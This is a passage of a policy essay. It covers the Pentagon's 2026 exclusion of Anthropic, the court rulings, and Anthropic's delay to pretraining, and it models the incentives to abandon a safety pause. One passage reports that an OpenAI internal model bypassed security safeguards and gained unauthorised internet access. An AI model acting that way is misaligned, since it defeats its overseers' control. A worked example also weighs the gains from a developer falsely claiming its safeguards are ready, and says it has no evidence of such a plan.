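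Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

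Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. Neither of Anthropic's two limits had anything to do with diversity, but Trump and Hegseth attacked them in the language conservatives had used against DEI.

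The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic could probably have done without it. Hegseth's ban reached much further, because many large American companies sell something to the military and would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. In this respect the threat was harsher than anything the FCC had done to companies seeking mergers, where the risk was a delay to one deal.

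Anthropic's rivals benefited from its break with the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly negotiated was "safety theater", though he had just lost the business and was not a neutral judge. Court documents later showed that OpenAI and other rivals were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the government, TechSpot reported. These companies gained by accepting terms that Anthropic had rejected. The government would have rewarded a reversal only if they had to withdraw an earlier public promise to get the work, which the court record does not establish.

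### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The department justified the designation in a four-page memo, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's posts, that warned of backdoors Anthropic demonstrably did not have. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

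A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The results differed mostly because the statutes were different.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
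| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |
| Practical effect | Ends the ban across government and Hegseth's wider boycott; the Pentagon may still choose other suppliers | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

The appeals court held that a company "manipulates" a product under the 2018 law when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but thought them irrelevant. This reasoning could apply to most other developers, because they also train their models to refuse some tasks.

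The courts also weighed the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer an agency's researchers. Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

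Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military that depends on a model has to know it will work in an emergency and cannot let its supplier decide which lawful operations to support. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. But it does not explain why the Pentagon's other suppliers, such as a company that sells it office furniture, should have to stop using Claude.

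The case is still open. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic without waiting for the outcome. It was about two-thirds of the way through by June, according to MeriTalk, and in September it expected to have moved all its classified AI work elsewhere by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

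### What exactly the government punished

The episode is the clearest evidence that the government will penalise an AI developer for keeping a commitment. Anthropic was penalised even though it had offered most of what the department wanted. By contrast, the FCC accepted letters from telephone companies that left the companies some room to interpret their promises.

But the government may have punished Anthropic for more than its commitment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, and grew further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. If she is right, a developer that quietly kept the same limits might have lost only its contract. No other developer held out for the same limits in private, so the effect of the limits can't be separated from the effect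 of the public criticism.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, and that its shares rose 17% on the first day. Investors might have paid more without the dispute, but they did not think it would ruin the company. Lin's rulings helped by blocking, from March, the parts of the ban that could have driven away ordinary commercial customers.

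The administration also kept working with Anthropic when it wanted something from the company. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Amodei had discussions at the White House about Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and the company called them productive. News reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. A developer whose model the government badly needs can evidently survive a dispute that might ruin a weaker developer.

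### The June ban and the September calls to slow down

The government has also stopped a release on safety grounds. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law, since no federal statute deals with AI safety as such. The ban ended with an agreement that let Anthropic release the models. The government penalized a developer that month over safeguards it considered weak, even though Trump also signed an order leaving companies to decide whether the government should review their new models.

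On September 12 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to include authoritarian governments (Cheng 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

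Trump rejected the idea within days, calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying, with China in mind, that "whoever wins AI, wins". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, also dismissed the risks as overblown.

The response from David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, matters more to a company considering a safety pause. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder newer rivals, but wrote that he supported any developer that slowed down out of fear of its own unreleased models. It should "stop pretending" that it needed permission. He added that such a company would also be protecting itself from lawsuits if its model caused a damaging cyberattack, which is a commercial reason to pause, unrelated to politics.

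Sacks's position leaves a developer free to pause, but it would have to do so alone, because competitors who agree to limit their development may break antitrust law and he offered no relief from it. Anthropic had just explained in version 3.0 why it could not promise to act alone. Still, a unilateral pause would not have defied anything Sacks asked for, whereas Anthropic's limits on military use had directly frustrated a government customer.

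Trump did not punish the companies that had called for a slowdown, despite what he said about them. On September 29 he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight of safety. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord is not legally enforceable, and those terms neither require a company to slow down nor penalise one that does. Anthropic signed it four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company as a risk to national security.

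## Whether abandoning an AI safety pause would be rewarded

Two months after signing the White House accord, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model without waiting for its competitors to slow down. Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Because this safety pause is still under way, we can use it to answer concretely who would reward a developer for abandoning one.

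### The terms of the delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the two main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment (reproduced in StanislavKrym's 2026 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The weights are the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and alignment is how closely its behaviour matches human values and intentions. He wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

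Anthropic has held back one model until its safeguards improve. This is narrower than a pause in AI development, and Amodei avoids calling it one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls such a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

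Much of Anthropic's other work continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, and limited its own use of one frontier model until it has tested that model further. Customers can still buy every existing Claude model.

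Under a separate rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help develop stronger ones, Rojas reports. Its researchers may use the model for security and safety work in that time. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

The staffing changes may be better evidence of Anthropic's intent than the dates. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees, including senior team leaders, to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. They came mainly from the teams that make models more capable, so Anthropic is giving up work that its competitors are still doing.

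*Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on the Tech Trenches site, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. However, the prospectus Anthropic had already filed on October 26 for its public share sale listed a decision to delay pretraining by "more than a month" among the company's risks. Because a company can be held liable for a false prospectus, the commentator accepts that Anthropic did move something in its schedule.

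### OpenAI's statement on the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles for the industry. The first would limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise over time. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

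*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports a proposal to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI will publish its own perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to do so.

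OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI did so after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A pause that follows an incident can end fairly naturally once the company has fixed the fault and can explain how. Anthropic named no fault, so it is harder to say what would justify ending its pause.

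### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, from $91.88 to $106.45. The wider market accounts for little of the rise, since the Nasdaq Composite gained only 1.45% that day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)). Taken alone, the rise suggests investors liked the delay, but several other events also affected Anthropic in particular.

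Anthropic was about to join MSCI's global share indexes, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock around the close of trading. Its shares had risen about 11% on Friday and were up more than 3% before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Friday's rise, to $91.88, followed a slide to roughly $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold the shares (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026)). An analyst had estimated that annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October (MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*). Reuters also reported that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about encryption.

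The essay contained good commercial news for Anthropic. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping the company replace outside software with its own, and shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some investors may have bought Anthropic for the same reason they sold those companies.

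The prospectus had disclosed the delay in pretraining five weeks earlier, so any effect was probably in the share price from the first day of trading, when there was no earlier price to compare it with. The hold on new releases seems to have been newer information, and the rise is mild evidence that it did not alarm investors. But the index funds' buying could easily have hidden a fall of several per cent.

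### What the government wants and what it controls

The administration clearly wants AI development to move quickly in general, since Trump dismissed the September warnings as a hoax. But no official is known to have asked Anthropic to start training sooner, and David Sacks had said that a developer afraid of its own models should slow down. Most likely, the White House would welcome an early end to the delay but not care much about it.

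The government's power over a training run is also limited. Verizon could not buy Frontier without the FCC's consent, but a developer needs no federal licence to train a model, so officials have no pending approval to withhold. Contracts give them little more influence. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue at the rate of its most recently reported quarter, when it took in $16.96 billion. Anthropic also lost that business over its terms of use, so resuming training would not bring it back. An administration could in principle speed up data centre permits for a favoured company, but state and local authorities issue many of them.

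Export rules are more important. In June the government used them to halt the release of two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks. This shows that the government can stop a developer, but not that it can make one go faster. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer to forcing a developer to act, but he wanted access to an existing model.

Export rules on chips also affect how hard it is for US developers to pause. Congress is negotiating over three proposals that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so slowing Chinese developers gives American ones more time to pause. Officials who refused such controls would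 make pausing harder, even if they never mentioned a pause.

### Customers and investors

Customers have a much stronger reason to want a safety pause to end than they had to want a diversity goal dropped. McDonald's had nothing new to sell after it retired its leadership diversity goals, whereas Anthropic will have a better product when it trains its next model. The company reportedly took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*), and it could hardly have grown that fast without releasing better models.

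Anthropic would have a financial incentive to abandon a pause under any president. It takes in $81 billion a year, or about $9.3 billion every six weeks. If the next model raised revenue by a fifth, which is an assumption, having it six weeks later would cost roughly $1.9 billion, far more than the $85 million or so that federal contractors had agreed to pay over their DEI programmes. Anthropic would recover some of the money if customers simply bought later, but some customers would switch if a rival released a better model first.

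A pause also means giving up more progress than it used to. Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley non-profit, to examine its internal data. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helps develop them. If that is right, a six-week pause now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have a year ago.

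Anthropic released two new models on November 9, so businesses that use Claude lose nothing from the delay until a competitor overtakes Claude. Pressure to end the delay should therefore be weakest now and grow with each release by a rival, especially if Anthropic extends the delay beyond January. However, some business customers may value a supplier that takes security seriously.

### Employees and the public

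Employees have more power at AI developers than at most companies, because few people can do the work and rivals are eager to hire them. Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, abandoning a pause would remove part of what attracts staff to Anthropic.

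Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice whether or not it persuaded them, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters. Not all employees favour caution. Axios reported that some at Anthropic believe humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected that idea and disputed the reporting.

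Unlike other audiences, staff moved to security and alignment work will also know whether the company met its new standard before pretraining began. Only insiders can judge whether a model's weights are safe from theft, whereas customers could read that an employer had cut its diversity team.

The public will probably influence AI developers more through the laws it supports than through what it buys. The Business Times describes growing public concern about AI's security risks and economic effects, but people who worry about AI won't necessarily punish a company that resumes training. After the DEI reversals, far more people told pollsters they had stopped buying from certain brands than Target's sales figures could account for. A training delay is also less visible to consumers than a shop, and someone who uses Claude at work may not have chosen it.

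### The case that the DEI precedent carries over

Like the diversity goals, Anthropic's delay is voluntary. The law did not require the company to choose January and does not require it to wait longer if its safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic can also loosen the commitment without announcing it. Its delay has no published test like McDonald's dated percentages, so the company has to satisfy only itself. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company must improve its models' capabilities more slowly, but he gave no measurable rate. The November delay has a date, but if pretraining starts in January, outsiders will not know whether the safeguards met the new standard or the company lowered it. The 14-day rule is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

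Another promise already seems to have weakened in practice, without the companies that made it having to announce a reversal. In September Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. thezvi approves of the promise but thinks neither company has fully kept it, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

Competitors may put more pressure on a developer to abandon a pause than they put on companies to abandon diversity programmes. When other companies dropped DEI, McDonald's could do the same with less embarrassment, but keeping its programme would not have become more expensive. When a rival resumes training, a developer that stays paused also starts to fall behind. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. A developer that suspects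 its rivals of secretly breaking a pause has a reason to resume training before they do so openly.

Anthropic's own history offers some support for the view that abandoning a pause would be rewarded. In February it dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Nine months later, it completed the largest initial public offering on record. Investors might have paid more if Anthropic had kept the promise, but they evidently did not see dropping it as a serious fault.

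### The case that it does not

Companies that dropped diversity goals were mostly responding to specific demands. Robby Starbuck organised customers, Brendan Carr wrote to companies that needed his agency's approval, and the Justice Department threatened contractors with fraud cases. Nobody in office has made a comparable demand that AI developers abandon a pause. Officials' general preference for speed may influence a developer, but much less than a letter from the official deciding on its merger would.

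Some safety promises also have legal force. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote its framework for that law separately from its scaling policy, so it can change the policy without changing the legally binding framework. The delay appears in an essay and a prospectus, so SB 53 probably does not cover it. Securities law would penalise Anthropic for lying to investors about the delay but would not require the company to continue it.

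The biggest difference between dropping a diversity commitment and abandoning a safety pause is the possible harm. If a company drops a mentoring scheme and regrets it, it can start another, although people who missed out in the meantime have still lost something. If a hostile government or a criminal group steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and a model that escapes human control might be even harder to contain. The developer would bear some of this loss, as Sacks pointed out in September, but not all of it, because the victims of a cyberattack usually can't recover everything they lose. The developer therefore has less reason to wait than the public would want.

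Many companies pleased the government by deleting "diversity" from their documents and pleased their employees by keeping the programmes. An AI developer also cannot treat a pause this way, because it is either pretraining the model or not, and a large run is hard to hide when it occupies expensive computers and many staff. It can, however, disguise how good its safeguards are when the run begins.

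### A worked example

The earlier model of a corporate reversal can combine these considerations, using invented numbers in billions of dollars. As before, an audience contributes w × (p − c). Suppose a developer openly ends a pause before meeting its own standard.

| Audience | Power (w) | Policy reaction (p) | Inconsistency cost (c) | w × (p − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors | 200 | 0.1 | 0.02 | +16 |
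| Employees | 60 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −12 |
| Public | 20 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −2 |
| Government that wants speed | 40 | 0.1 | 0 | +4 |
| Government that wants caution | 40 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −16 |

The original model did not account for accidents, so this version adds their expected cost. If ending the pause early raises the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point, and such an incident would cost the company 500, the expected loss from ending it early is 5.

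If the government wants speed, the company gains 1 by ending the pause (16 − 12 − 2 + 4 − 5). If the government wants caution, the company loses 19, and if the government does not care, it loses 3. The government's approval can therefore change the decision, but only because the other items nearly cancel out.

The gain of 1 also disappears if the extra chance of an incident is 1.2 percentage points instead of 1, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. An executive who wants to resume could choose the lower figure in good faith. Holden Karnofsky described this temptation when he defended Anthropic's new scaling policy. It is a stronger reason to doubt a pause than the prospect of a reward from Washington.

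Now suppose the company falsely claims to have met its standard, and outsiders believe it. Customers and investors get the new model and see no broken promise, so they contribute 20. The public and the government have nothing to react to. Employees know the truth, so their reaction still subtracts 12, and the expected loss from an incident is still 5. The company gains 3 under either government, which is better than if it had ended the pause openly. This calculation shows only the incentives. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI plans to do this.

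An employee or outside evaluator might expose a quiet reversal. If exposure had the same consequences as an open reversal, a company under a government that wants speed would still gain 1, so the risk would not deter it. Under a government that wants caution, exposure would turn a gain of 3 into a loss of 19, so a quiet reversal would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below about 14%. Evaluators therefore restrain a developer most when someone with power cares about their findings.

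### After the midterms

The government may soon become more cautious about AI. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterms, and The Business Times reports that these victories and public concern have made Congress more likely to pass AI safety laws. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic may begin pretraining.

The midterm results don't show what voters think about AI any more clearly than the 2024 results showed what they thought about DEI. Political committees linked to the AI industry spent money on both sides, and voters had many other concerns. The midterms do, however, determine who will run committees, call witnesses and write bills.

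Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto legislation, so for two years developers will probably face a White House that wants speed and a Congress with more members who want caution. The White House controls purchasing and the enforcement of export rules. Congress can demand documents and attach provisions to bills that the president needs, such as the defence legislation in which chips are now being negotiated. Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules, which would mean developers had to satisfy state officials too.

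A developer that quietly ended a pause in 2027 might not be exposed until a later government was in office. In the worked example, if exposure were certain, a 5% chance that the later government would want caution would be enough to make the reversal unprofitable. If the chance of exposure were only one in four, the chance of a cautious government would have to exceed 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the prospect of a new government deters a developer much more if outsiders can find out what it did.

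Amodei's legislative proposals would change both probabilities. He wants evaluators inside every frontier developer, which would make exposure more likely. He also wants regulators to be able to block training when a model's safeguards fall short of its capabilities, a power the government now lacks. A future administration that wanted faster AI development could still decline to use that power, but the developer would no longer be the only judge of whether it had kept its commitment to pause.
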